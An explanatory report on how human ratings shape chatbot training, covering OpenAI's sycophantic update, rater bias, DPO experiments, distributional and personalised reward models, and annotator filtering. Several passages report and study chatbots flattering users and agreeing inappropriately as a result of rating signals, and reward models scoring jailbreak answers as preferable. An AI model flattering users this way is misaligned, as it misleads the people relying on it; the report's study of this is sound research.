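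OpenAI said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", which fits the experiments on how people rate sycophantic answers. This can happen even if people don't prefer agreement, as long as agreement makes satisfied people more likely to leave a rating. Suppose 1,000 people see each of two answers, one that agrees with the user and one that corrects them, and each answer satisfies 700 people and dissatisfies 300. Dissatisfied people click thumbs down 3% of the time in both cases. Satisfied people click thumbs up 2% of the time after a correction but 4% of the time after agreement, because being praised makes them more inclined to give praise. The agreeing answer then gets 28 thumbs up and 9 down, or 76% approval, while the correction gets 14 up and 9 down, or 61%.

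Users who click thumbs up or down may differ from those who don't. Survey researchers call this non-response bias, and collecting more clicks won't remove it. Thumbs ratings also depend on how generous or harsh each rater is. Asking people to compare answers protects against this, but voters on public comparison sites still choose whether to take part. Chatbot Arena's creators expected its visitors to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try new models, and the questions these visitors choose also affect the rankings.

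OpenAI's tests before the launch had much the same weakness as its training data. The new model did well on automated evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, whose ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. Because user approval was also part of the training signal, this test was unlikely to reveal the model's sycophancy.

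Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. Unlike ordinary users, these testers knew the Model Spec, the company's written principles for model behaviour, and had the task of looking for departures from it. OpenAI launched the model anyway because the users' response was positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

The episode is the clearest public case of user feedback helping to make a deployed model worse, but the evidence comes from OpenAI's own early assessment. OpenAI did not publish the weights of its reward signals or an experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably contributed, but how much is unknown. Memory may have contributed too. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

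OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user tests look good. Measuring long-term satisfaction would capture some of what people learn after acting on advice. But it would also miss users who leave in frustration, because they stop supplying data.

### Whether human ratings still matter

By 2025, human ratings were already one of several inputs to training, and these effects would matter less if ratings became a minor part of it. OpenAI's account of the April update describes reinforcement learning with signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and liked by users. Before that stage, models learn from example answers written by people or by existing models.

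In some areas, developers need few ratings because a computer can check the result. 凤凰网's feature gives software as the main example, since a program can test whether code runs. Companies are also trying to automate the rating work. Tom's Hardware, citing a 2025 WIRED report, wrote that Google was working on an AI model to rate responses while its contractors were losing their jobs. Many of those dismissed blamed their dismissal on their complaints about pay rather than on automation.

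Companies still pay for human judgement, however. Tech Times UK cites an internal document showing that a single OpenAI project can involve more than 10,000 contractors, and Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it uses human review to improve its models. AITraining.jobs counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. These sources don't measure how much human judgement influences the final models, and many of the jobs involve writing material instead of rating it.

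In Katya's first project at Mercor, hundreds of people wrote questions that users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made that answer ideal. According to 凤凰网, the industry turned to this method because ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but weren't reliable enough to be useful. AI companies have paid billions of dollars for professionals to define good work in fields such as finance and advertising, where no automatic test exists.

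Written criteria remove one source of hidden context because anyone can read them. But the choice of criteria still depends on who writes them, and the doctor and the patient in the ibuprofen case would probably write different lists. If the writer forgets a criterion, every answer is graded without it. Katya had to decide what made an answer ideal without knowing whom it was for, because nobody had told her which company she was working for or what the project was meant to achieve.

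Ratings can also shape a product without being used to train it. Google told Engadget that its raters' scores "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help to measure how well its systems work. Companies still use such measurements to make decisions, as OpenAI did when it launched the sycophantic update. A company that builds several models and releases the one people rate highest is applying best-of-N selection to whole models instead of single answers, and it will tend to pick the one that best suits its raters' habits.

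## Training experiments that compare sources of feedback

A difference between raters may not affect the trained model. A rater's general harshness cancels out when they compare responses, noise can hide a small difference, and a reward model can sometimes infer hidden context from the text it receives. To show that hidden context misleads reward models, researchers therefore have to train models on different sources of feedback and compare the results. Few have done this, and those who have mostly used small models and often relied on an AI judge to measure the outcome.

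### Models trained on different groups' ratings

Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings from their survey of Americans and Germans. They chose uncensored versions, which left plenty of room for the ratings to reduce toxicity. Their main training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but an answer's score measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the chatbot is to write it than before training.

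Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings from two groups of raters, and GPT-4o-mini scored the resulting models' answers. Models trained on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware answers 5.0 percentage points more often than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on White raters' ratings did so 4.7 points more often than models trained on Black raters' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings gave answers that were 3.4 points less toxic, on a scale of 0 to 100, than models trained on men's ratings.

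Group differences in ratings can therefore carry over into trained models, but for emotional awareness the direction reversed. In the survey, conservatives gave higher scores for this quality than liberals did, and Black raters gave higher scores than White raters did, but models trained on the more generous groups' ratings scored lower. This may be because DPO needs pairs in which one answer was rated above the other, and people who give nearly every answer top marks supply few of them. If so, the gap between the models reflects how the groups used the scale rather than what they want from a chatbot.

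The choice of judge could also matter. Ali and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge emotional awareness, and didn't ask Black or conservative raters which model they preferred. AI judges can agree with one group of people more than another. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) gave three open models comparisons that crowdworkers and screened experts had already judged. All three models agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. So Ali and colleagues showed that different groups' ratings can lead to different models, but not that any group ended up with a model that served it badly.

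The groups also rated partly different answers, all drawn from one pool of about 1,760. The 138 Black participants gave 690 ratings of each quality, enough to cover about a third of the pool. If the researchers drew an equal number of White participants' ratings at random, only about a third of the answers in one set would also appear in the other. Random assignment prevents a systematic difference between the sets, but one group could still have received more informative answers by chance.

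Training seven models doesn't protect against that kind of luck, because all seven learned from the same two sets of ratings. The significance tests account for variation between models but not for variation in which raters or answers were sampled, so the reported p-values (0.001 to 0.010) make the group differences look more certain than they are.

### A panel chosen to resemble the public

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested whether feedback from raters who resemble the public produces a model closer to what the public wants. They chose raters by sortition, the lottery within quotas that organisers use to fill citizens' assemblies. The 145 PRISM participants they selected roughly matched American adults in age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status.

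The researchers used DPO to train Llama models of three sizes on the panel's choices or on other selections from PRISM. They evaluated the models against 75 principles from an earlier project in which about 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on rules for AI. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers.

| Training data | Raters | Pairs of answers | Approximate passes through the data | Rank |
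|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel chosen by lottery | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 1 |
| PRISM's American sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2 |
| Everyone, weighted by their chance of joining the panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 4 |

The ranking was the same at all three sizes. At the largest, 8 billion parameters, the panel's model beat the unweighted model 61.8% of the time. But the higher-ranked models also made more passes through their data, because every model received the same number of training steps and the smaller datasets were repeated. The ranking held when the researchers shortened the training of the top two models so that those two changed about as much as the others, which makes extra training a less likely explanation. However, no model in the comparison was trained on 145 participants picked purely at random, so the experiment can't separate the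 benefit of a representative panel from the effect of using a small one.

The weighted version is a cleaner test because it keeps all the data. Sana and colleagues proved that its training objective equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery could pick. If panels helped because they resembled the public, weighting should have helped about as much as the typical panel. But the weighted version won only 52.0% of its contests with the unweighted version. Even that small gain may come from giving each participant equal influence, which the unweighted version didn't do.

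American values also seem unlikely to explain the panel's success, since only 56 of its 145 members took part from the United States, and the panel still beat PRISM's American sample. The comparison changed the conversations as well as the raters, because PRISM participants chose their own topics.

### What developers do with the ratings

Ali and colleagues also varied how they prepared their toxicity ratings for training. The table gives the reduction in toxicity compared with the original models, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

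| Versions compared | Reduction in toxicity | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating – majority vote for each answer | 24.2 – 15.8 | 8.4 |
| Average rating – majority vote for each answer | 22.9 – 15.8 | 7.1 |
| Five-point – two-point scale | 24.2 – 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Ratings of toxicity – ratings of emotional awareness | 24.3 – 14.6 | 9.7 |
| DPO – GRPO, a reinforcement learning method | 15.9 – 2.0 | 13.9 |

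The paper reports the effects of design choices as relative percentages, which can't be compared directly with the gaps of 3.4 to 5.0 points between groups. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and a five-point scale reduced it 22% more than a two-point scale did. In points, the advantage of the five-point scale is 4.4, not much more than the 3.4-point gap between women's and men's ratings.

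Ali and colleagues take the 53% as a sign that disagreement carries useful information, which majority voting suppresses. Keeping every rating also made the dataset about three times as large, since each answer had about three raters. But size explains little of the result, because averaging the ratings, which leaves one label per answer, did nearly as well.

The success of averaging also weakens the case for preserving disagreement, since an average hides dissent as a vote does. A likelier explanation for the weaker results of majority voting is that it works badly with three raters and five options. If the raters choose "strongly disagree", "disagree" and "agree", no option has a majority and the label has to be picked at random, whereas an average uses all three ratings. Using one rater's label for each answer reduced toxicity by 14.6 points, almost as much as voting did. Keeping only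 the answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by only 3.9 points, but raters agreed fully on only about 15% of answers, so those models had very little training data.

The comparison of scales has a similar limit. Everyone rated on five points, and the researchers merged the categories afterwards. Their two-point version also dropped neutral ratings. The result therefore measures the loss from discarding detail, not how people would answer if they had only two options. *Poolwise* (2026) reports a comparable loss in a small reward model, which picked the better answer in 65.0% of pairs after training on ratings reduced to two values, compared with 68.6% without that reduction.

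### Two criteria in one dataset

The best-controlled comparison in the study by Ali and colleagues is between ratings of emotional awareness and ratings of toxicity, because the same people rated the same answers for both. Training on ratings of emotional awareness reduced toxicity by 9.7 points less than training on ratings of toxicity did, but both improved emotional awareness by similar amounts. Which question a developer asks can therefore matter more than which group answers it, at least for these two qualities.

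Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier tested what happens when a developer trains a reward model on labels that mix two criteria without indicating which one applied. They used Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, in which raters had judged some answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B on each set of labels and on both together. They then tested the models on 187 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each had one safe and one unsafe answer.

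| Labels used in training | Scored the unsafe answer higher | Picked the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

An unsafe answer often does more of what the user asked than a refusal. When the reward model doesn't receive the criterion behind each label, it combines the two criteria by Borda count, and the unsafe answer's helpfulness can outweigh its harm. The model that achieved 3.7% was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers, so that figure isn't a realistic target. A reward model that received the criterion along with the text would be a fairer benchmark, but the experiment didn't include one.

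The researchers also had to hide the criterion, because most of the prompts in the harmlessness half of the original data were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and a reward model could infer the criterion from them. They did this by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original raters, it agreed with them only 63% of the time. The experiment shows that a hidden criterion can do real damage, but ordinary prompts, like those in the original data, may contain enough clues to limit it. The researchers didn't train a chatbot, so the 25.1% describes a reward model's choices, not how often a chatbot would misbehave.

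### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues call their remedy, a range of scores for each answer, distributional preference learning. One version predicts a bell curve, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. It treats each comparison as if someone drew a score at random from each answer's curve and chose the higher one, so that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

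where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The other version assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores. In both, training adjusts the spreads as well as the averages until the predicted choices match the labels.

The spreads lead to a measure of how much hidden context a dataset contains:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the mean scores}}{\text{variance of the mean scores} + \text{average variance within answers}}$$

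An r² of 1 means that the text fully determines the score. The version with bell curves gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 when the two were combined. The method thus detected the mixture without any record of the criteria. The version with ten scores showed the same pattern at lower values (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41). Because r² for the same helpfulness labels differed between versions, the measure is only useful for comparing datasets under one version of the method. Random errors by raters also lower r².

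A developer can also use the spread to rank answers cautiously, by each answer's first percentile, the score it would fall below only 1% of the time. Suppose a safe answer has a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and an unsafe one has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The unsafe answer has the higher mean, but the safe answer ranks higher because its first percentile is about −0.2, compared with −2.0 for the unsafe one.

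Cautious scoring reduced the share of test cases in which the unsafe answer won from 32.1% to 13.4% for the version with ten scores, and from 30.5% to 20.3% for the version with bell curves. Part of this improvement only offset the fact that both versions did worse than the standard reward model when ranked by their means. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only slightly, to about 66% for both.

Cautious scoring works for jailbreaks because the developer wants to reject an answer that fails either criterion. In the grant example, it would backfire. Even if the method learned the true averages and spreads, the first percentile would be about −7.3 for the grant information and about −0.1 for the other content. The chatbot would be steered away from the grant information, despite its higher average, because cautious scoring treats an answer that a minority badly needs as a risk.

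### Tests on real disagreements

The 2023 experiments used a disagreement that the researchers had built into the data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied disagreements that arose naturally in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, after obtaining the individual labels for both. Raters were clearly divided over 39% of the comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers examined samples of these cases and found that the most common cause was the length of the answers. Other causes included formatting and ambiguous requests. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases.

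Standard reward models scored many of these divided cases as if the raters had agreed. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's five-point ratings, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed, and 1.34 points apart when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. The researchers then tested whether different methods could tell divided comparisons from agreed ones. In the last two columns of the table, a score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

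| Method | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, MultiPref | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained on every label | 64.8% | 67.8% | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Bell curves, 2023 version | 53.3% | 57.4% | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Bell curves, revised | 66.4% | 68.4% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Predicted share of raters giving each score from 1 to 5 | – | 65.9% | – | 0.65 |

The 2023 version matched the standard method on hh-rlhf but was barely better than chance at picking the preferred answer in MultiPref, so its performance may depend heavily on the data or the training set-up. Zhang and colleagues' revised version also learns from ties and from how strongly raters preferred an answer, and it accounts for people's tendency to give similar answers similar scores. These changes restored the accuracy, but detection of comparisons that divided raters remained modest. Given one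 comparison that divided raters and one on which they agreed, the best method, at 0.65, would identify the divided one about two times in three.

Other researchers object that these methods don't track who gave each label. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that a rater's hidden context persists from one rating to the next, whereas distributional preference learning averages over it separately for each answer. That method could show that scores vary widely for both grant information and advice on expensive colleges, but not that the students who want the first have little use for the second. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) instead estimates a hidden variable from several of one person's choices and gives it to the reward model. *PEBS* (2026) corrects only for how each person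 uses a scale from 0 to 100, because a reward model fitted to everyone's pooled scores learns from an average rater who matches nobody.

### Influences nobody has traced into a trained model

The training experiments on personal context cover broad groups, such as women and liberals. Expertise would be easy to add, because MultiPref contains labels from two crowdworkers and two experts for each of its 10,461 comparisons. Jha found that when the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the pairs picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. But when Jha ranked six chatbots by each group's labels, the two rankings were identical.

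Jha conjectures that the differences between the experts' and crowdworkers' labels would carry over into training but didn't test this. A reward model might reproduce the differences, since it learns from individual labels, or lose them, since it averages over many. A researcher could test this by training one reward model on the experts' labels and another on the crowdworkers'. The test would also need reward models trained on random halves of the labels as a control, because the two experts disagreed with each other on half of the comparisons.

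Temporary states such as tiredness are harder to study. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that no one knows how much these states affect trained models. They add that the usual check on a reward model, its accuracy on labels held back from training, can't reveal the problem if the same strained raters supplied those labels. A reward model that had learned to favour long answers from tired raters would score better on this check than one that had not.

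The experiments on task context varied the criteria, the rating format and, for the classifiers that Kern and colleagues trained, the screen layout. None of them varied the time limit or the version of the guidelines, the two conditions that paid raters complain about most specifically.

Conversational context has the least evidence. Liang and colleagues came closest to testing it when they trained chatbots on immediate and hindsight ratings, but a language model supplied those ratings. The studies that varied how much of a conversation human raters saw did not train models on the resulting labels. Researchers could have two groups compare the same answers, one after reading the whole conversation and the other after reading only the last message, and train a reward model on each group's labels. Both reward models would receive the full conversation. If how much the raters saw matters, deleting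 the mention of kidney disease from the ibuprofen conversation should change the first model's scores much more than the second's.

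## Ways to account for context, and which influences to keep

Before correcting for an influence on ratings, a developer has to decide whether it is an error or useful information. Few people would want a chatbot to give long answers because its raters were tired. It is harder to say whether a chatbot should reflect differences between rich and poor students, or between two cultures, because the answer depends on what the developer wants the ratings for.

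### What the ratings are for

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. Raters can extend the designers' judgement by deciding cases as the designers would if they had the time. They can supply evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they can hold authority, in which case the developer has a reason to follow their decision because of whom they represent, even if it doesn't agree.

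Suppose 20% of raters in one country and 70% in another call the same joke about a funeral offensive. If the raters' role is to extend the designers' judgement, and company policy allows dark humour that targets nobody in particular, the "offensive" labels are mistakes in both countries. The developer can overrule them and explain the policy better.

If the raters supply evidence, the right treatment depends on what the developer wants to know. If the joke contains a slur that only people in the second country recognise, their labels reflect knowledge that the other raters lack and deserve more weight. But if the developer wants to know what each community finds offensive, neither group is wrong. The answer is 20% in one country and 70% in the other, and averaging them would give 45%, which is wrong for both countries.

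If the raters have authority, they decide whether the chatbot may tell the joke. Suppose the first country has three times the population of the second, and everyone who finds the joke offensive votes against it. Only 32.5% of a panel drawn in proportion to population would object, so the joke would pass. The smaller country could lose every such vote, so a fair procedure might have to protect it.

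Coyne works out what each role implies for a rating project.

| Raters' role | Whom to recruit | How to check labels | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Against the designers' own labels | Mostly error |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | By agreement between raters | Mostly error |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Not by agreement | Part of the finding |
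| Authority | A random, representative sample | Not by agreement | A dispute to settle fairly |

Mixing the roles can defeat a project's purpose. OpenAI wrote that it was aligning InstructGPT to its researchers' preferences, and it tended to reject applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. This filter makes sense when raters are meant to apply the designers' judgement, but it would make a survey of public opinion unrepresentative. In 2022, Anthropic largely let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, so disagreement among them is less clearly an error.

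Coyne recommends separate training pipelines for different qualities. A company may choose its chatbot's tone, people with relevant knowledge should check medication doses, and community standards should determine what counts as offensive. Coyne would leave political controversies to raters with authority, including whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election. Who won is a matter of fact, and people could reasonably object to a panel deciding whether a chatbot may state it. Separate pipelines also need more computing power, and somebody still has to decide how much each quality counts.

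Tiredness is easier to classify. A tired rater applies company policy less reliably than a rested one, gives weaker evidence and represents the public no better. Screen layout and the order of the answers shouldn't influence the result either. A developer can treat the effects of all three as errors, whatever the raters' role.

### When raters answer different questions

Some disagreements that look like differences in values come from an ambiguous question. In the ibuprofen case, suppose the doctor takes "helpful" to mean complete and the patient takes it to mean easy to act on. They choose different answers, yet both might agree that B is more complete and A is easier to act on. The developer should fix the question, for example by asking about each quality separately. The developer has to decide whose priorities count only if the two still disagree about which quality matters more for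 this user.

When instructions are vague, raters may apply different standards, and the dataset then mixes labels based on each. Coyne calls this "fragmentation". For example, OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but a rater could read this as a request to apply company policy, personal standards or those of the community.

A user's request can be just as unclear. Zhang and colleagues studied comparisons on which raters disagreed, and found that ambiguous requests contributed to 20% of the cases they examined in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2. One user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. In one answer the chatbot introduced itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and asked what to do next. A clarifying question is sometimes the best reply to such a request, but Zhang and colleagues also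 found that AI judges in a benchmark unfairly penalised chatbots for asking one.

Raters who share a definition may still be unable to apply it. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) compared which plans people preferred for answering mathematics and trivia questions with how well those plans worked. The preferences did not accurately predict which plans helped, whether the researchers measured accuracy, speed or a combination. If "helpful" means that the user succeeds, the developer has to measure success, because rewording the question put to raters won't be enough.

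### Better questions and records

Some of this confusion remains even when raters have detailed definitions. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), people judged conversations against written definitions of several kinds of harm. Three raters were not unanimous about intent in 23 conversations per 1,000 for hate speech, 43 for harassment and 301 for non-violent crime. Some raters had put a conversation under a related category, such as financial harm, instead of judging each category separately. A yes-or-no question for each category might prevent that mistake.

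Clear criteria can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn values such as supportiveness and social harmony into grading criteria for an AI judge, then trained a small Llama model on the judge's scores. The trained model agreed with users inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than a version trained on criteria that played down the same values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random sometimes raised such agreement and sometimes lowered it.

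A developer can measure how consistent raters are by showing them some items twice, and can test the effect of phrasing by rewording others. Measuring consistency across a whole dataset takes relatively few repeats. If people repeat their choice about 68% of the time, as in the small three-day study, about 930 repeats are enough to measure the rate to within three percentage points. Measuring it for each rater takes far more. With 1,000 raters, getting to within even ten points for each would take about 84 repeats per person, or 84,000 extra judgements. Testing other wordings, layouts or times of day would add to that total.

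Recording how raters work takes less of their time. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked raters' mouse movements as they read. Raters agreed more on items they re-read and less on items where they followed long, looping paths through the text. Reading less of an answer was not linked to disagreement. Such records can help distinguish uncertain raters from careless ones, though they don't prove what a rater was thinking.

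Many developers also remove raters whose labels look unusual. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common filters on two datasets with known spammers (people who answered without doing the task properly). One dataset was a version of DICES in which 19 of the 123 raters were spammers. The filters often removed people who sincerely disagreed. Once the filters had removed more than about 5% of raters, the average labels moved further from those of the genuine raters.

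The filters failed partly because they are designed to catch random answers, while the spammers who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. Suppose the majority calls eight of ten conversations safe. A worker who clicks "safe" ten times without reading matches the majority on eight. A careful worker who agrees about the two unsafe conversations but sees a problem in three others matches it on only seven, so a filter based on agreement would remove the careful worker first.

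*NUTMEG* (2025) describes a method that estimates a separate correct label for each group, so that a group's shared view doesn't count as spam. In simulations, the method recovered most of a minority's labels when the minority supplied a quarter as much data as the majority, but with lower accuracy. It also has little data for its estimate when only one or two members of a group rate an item. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out items with high disagreement, which removes real disputes along with mistakes.

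Training raters, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did with their driving game, suits a developer who wants them to apply a fixed standard, but it would distort a survey of community views. Better collection can reduce errors that come from the task or the rater's condition, but developers would still have to choose between the doctor's priorities and the patient's, and any fact the user never mentioned would still be missing.

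### Giving the reward model the context

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, divide the reward model's job into two steps. The first is to identify the context, such as the user's purpose, and the second is to score the answers given that context. They prove that the total error is at most the sum of the errors from the two steps. When there is one true context c and the system assumes ĉ,

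$$|\Delta_c - \hat{\Delta}_{\hat{c}}| \le |\Delta_c - \hat{\Delta}_c| + |\hat{\Delta}_c - \hat{\Delta}_{\hat{c}}|$$

where Δ is the true gap in value between two answers and Δ̂ is the model's estimate. Suppose answer B is better by 2 for the woman with kidney disease. A reward model that knows about the disease puts the gap at 1.7, while one that assumes healthy kidneys puts it at −1. The first term is then 0.3 and the second is 2.7. Asking about her kidneys would help far more than collecting more comparisons.

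To test the second step, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which the better answer depends on the context. One request is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student in a nutrition class needs the answer with health facts, and a student in a business competition needs the one about sales. The table shows how often two reward models picked the right answer. Both are based on the same 7-billion-parameter model, but they trained the second on such examples.

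| Test | Ordinary model, without – with context | Context-trained model, without – with context |
|---|---|---|
| Context given as a criterion | 51.0% – 86.7% | 51.1% – 98.5% |
| Context given as a scenario | 51.0% – 74.9% | 51.1% – 96.2% |
| Chatbot Arena, context guessed by GPT-4 | 77.6% – 79.3% | 77.2% – 78.1% |

A model can't pass the first two tests without the context, because every preference in them reverses in another example. On the last test, which uses real people's choices, a guessed context added only one or two points. The context-trained model reached 90.9% when GPT-4 wrote the context after seeing which answer the person had chosen, but a context written that way can give the answer away. The method therefore works well when the developer knows the context but helps little when the context is guessed.

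Reward models can also fail to follow the context they are given. Pitis and colleagues gave reward models an instruction that bad answers should get higher scores. On Chatbot Arena, the context-trained model still scored the answer people had preferred higher 52% of the time, when it should almost never have done so.

They also tested whether a user's profile could be inferred from a few choices. GPT-4 Turbo made choices on behalf of five invented users and then inferred each profile from a sample of those choices. The context-trained model predicted other choices by the same users with 53% accuracy without a profile, 64% with one inferred from two choices, 76% with one inferred from 32, and 80% with the true profile. Real people are less consistent than a model simulating a fixed profile, so inferring their profiles would probably require more choices. The examples were single exchanges,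 mostly in English.

A user's profile can be correct and still not apply to a particular request. Someone who likes jokes may not want one in a letter of condolence. For *PairPref* (2026), two people judged whether a user's stored preference applied in each of 400 situations, and they agreed 99% of the time. They agreed less about which replies were acceptable. At least one of them found no acceptable reply in 46 situations, but both found none in only 20 of those.

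In principle, the same method could remove an unwanted influence. If each label included whether the rater was tired, the reward model could learn, for example, that rested raters choose the longer answer 40% of the time and tired raters 70%. The developer would then set that input to "rested" whenever the model scores an answer. This works only for recorded influences, and it doesn't settle which contexts a chatbot should serve.

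### Reward models for individuals and groups

A developer who can't describe what makes raters differ can instead fit a reward model to each person's choices. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) describes a recent version, in which everyone shares a few scoring functions and each person weights them differently. With two functions, the score that person u gives answer y to prompt x is

$$r_u(x,y) = w_{u,1}\,\phi_1(x,y) + w_{u,2}\,\phi_2(x,y)$$

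If one function happened to reward detail and the other directness, the doctor might put most weight on the first and the patient on the second. The goal of training is to find functions and starting weights that can be adjusted to a new person from a few choices.

The researchers tested this on PRISM participants whose choices were not used to train the shared functions. The new method predicted these people's choices 65.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% for a single model for everyone. Of six other personalised methods, one beat the single model by 0.3 percentage points, one tied with it and four did worse. The gain was larger on a dataset of summaries, where each new person supplied 50 comparisons and accuracy rose from 67.8% to 69.6%.

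One version of the new method was right only 38% of the time for the tenth of PRISM participants it served worst, which is worse than guessing. This is only weak evidence that personalisation fails a particular kind of person. Some of these participants may have unusual tastes, but chance alone would produce about the same figure if the method were equally accurate for everyone and each person had about ten test comparisons.

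*PRISM-X* is a more direct test, because people judged models trained on their own ratings. Two years after PRISM, 530 participants talked to four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which. They rated a version trained on everybody's PRISM choices 4.3 points higher than the original model on a 100-point scale. A version that also learned a short code for each person scored 5.8 points higher than the original, so individual tailoring added about 1.5 points to the gain from pooled training. A version given a written description of the participant scored 3.6 points lower than the original, largely because its answers were shorter.

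Many personalisation methods have never been tested on real users' preferences. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), which adapts reward models to users, reports results on three benchmarks with constructed or simulated preferences. In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o read each participant's real conversations and, playing that participant, tried to pick their favourite of four models. It succeeded only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The participants' own scores and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time.

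Personalisation may also reward flattery. In *PRISM-X*, both versions trained on preferences were more sycophantic than the others, by half a point on a ten-point scale. Participants also gave sycophantic conversations higher ratings, even after the researchers accounted for length. Personalisation isn't the only cause, since pooled training had this effect too. But a reward model fitted to one person has fewer labels from others to offset that person's preference for agreement.

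Evidence from chatbots supports this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, and placing a matching user profile just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Placing a conversation with a different user there also raised it, so the models were not simply adapting to the person asking. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also linked stored user profiles to more agreement, though GPT-5.1 was an exception. A developer who personalises a chatbot therefore needs to test it on questions where the user is wrong.

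Fitting a model to one person also takes personal data. *PRISM-X* participants gave methods that learn from ratings or stated preferences an average acceptability score of 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological traits. But the more acceptable kind of data is scarce. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) started with 13,383 Chatbot Arena users, and only 131 were left after the researchers required at least five comparisons per person and kept only questions on which tastes might differ.

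Bigger reward models don't make up for the missing data. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a model with 1.8 billion parameters outranked one with 20 billion from the same family. Pooling data by group gives a model more to learn from, but small groups still supply few labels, and Ali and colleagues found little agreement within groups. A model trained on women's feedback may serve a woman whose tastes differ from the average woman's no better than a model trained on everyone's.

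Personal reward models address lasting differences between people. They don't correct a rater's misunderstanding of the question, and if someone gave all their ratings on one tired evening, the model would treat the effects of tiredness as lasting preferences. They also shouldn't be used to decide which facts to include, because a patient who dislikes warnings still needs to know about a dangerous drug interaction.

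### Keeping several acceptable answers

Sometimes people who prefer different answers would accept either. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. One person may date it to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and another to 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. If raters have to choose one date, the data can't show that they would have accepted both.

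Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to mark answers as acceptable or unacceptable instead of picking the best one. Each of 107 prompts had three answers, and three people judged each answer. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support. The researchers call the additional answers a hidden consensus, because a system that keeps only the best answer would discard them.

The 79% is about what chance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The result shows that people often accept more than one answer, but not that they agree on which ones. Their written reasons are some evidence that they considered their choices. For example, two of the three people who judged one answer about showing solidarity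 with Gaza at work accepted it, and it won support for balancing moral principle against career obligations.

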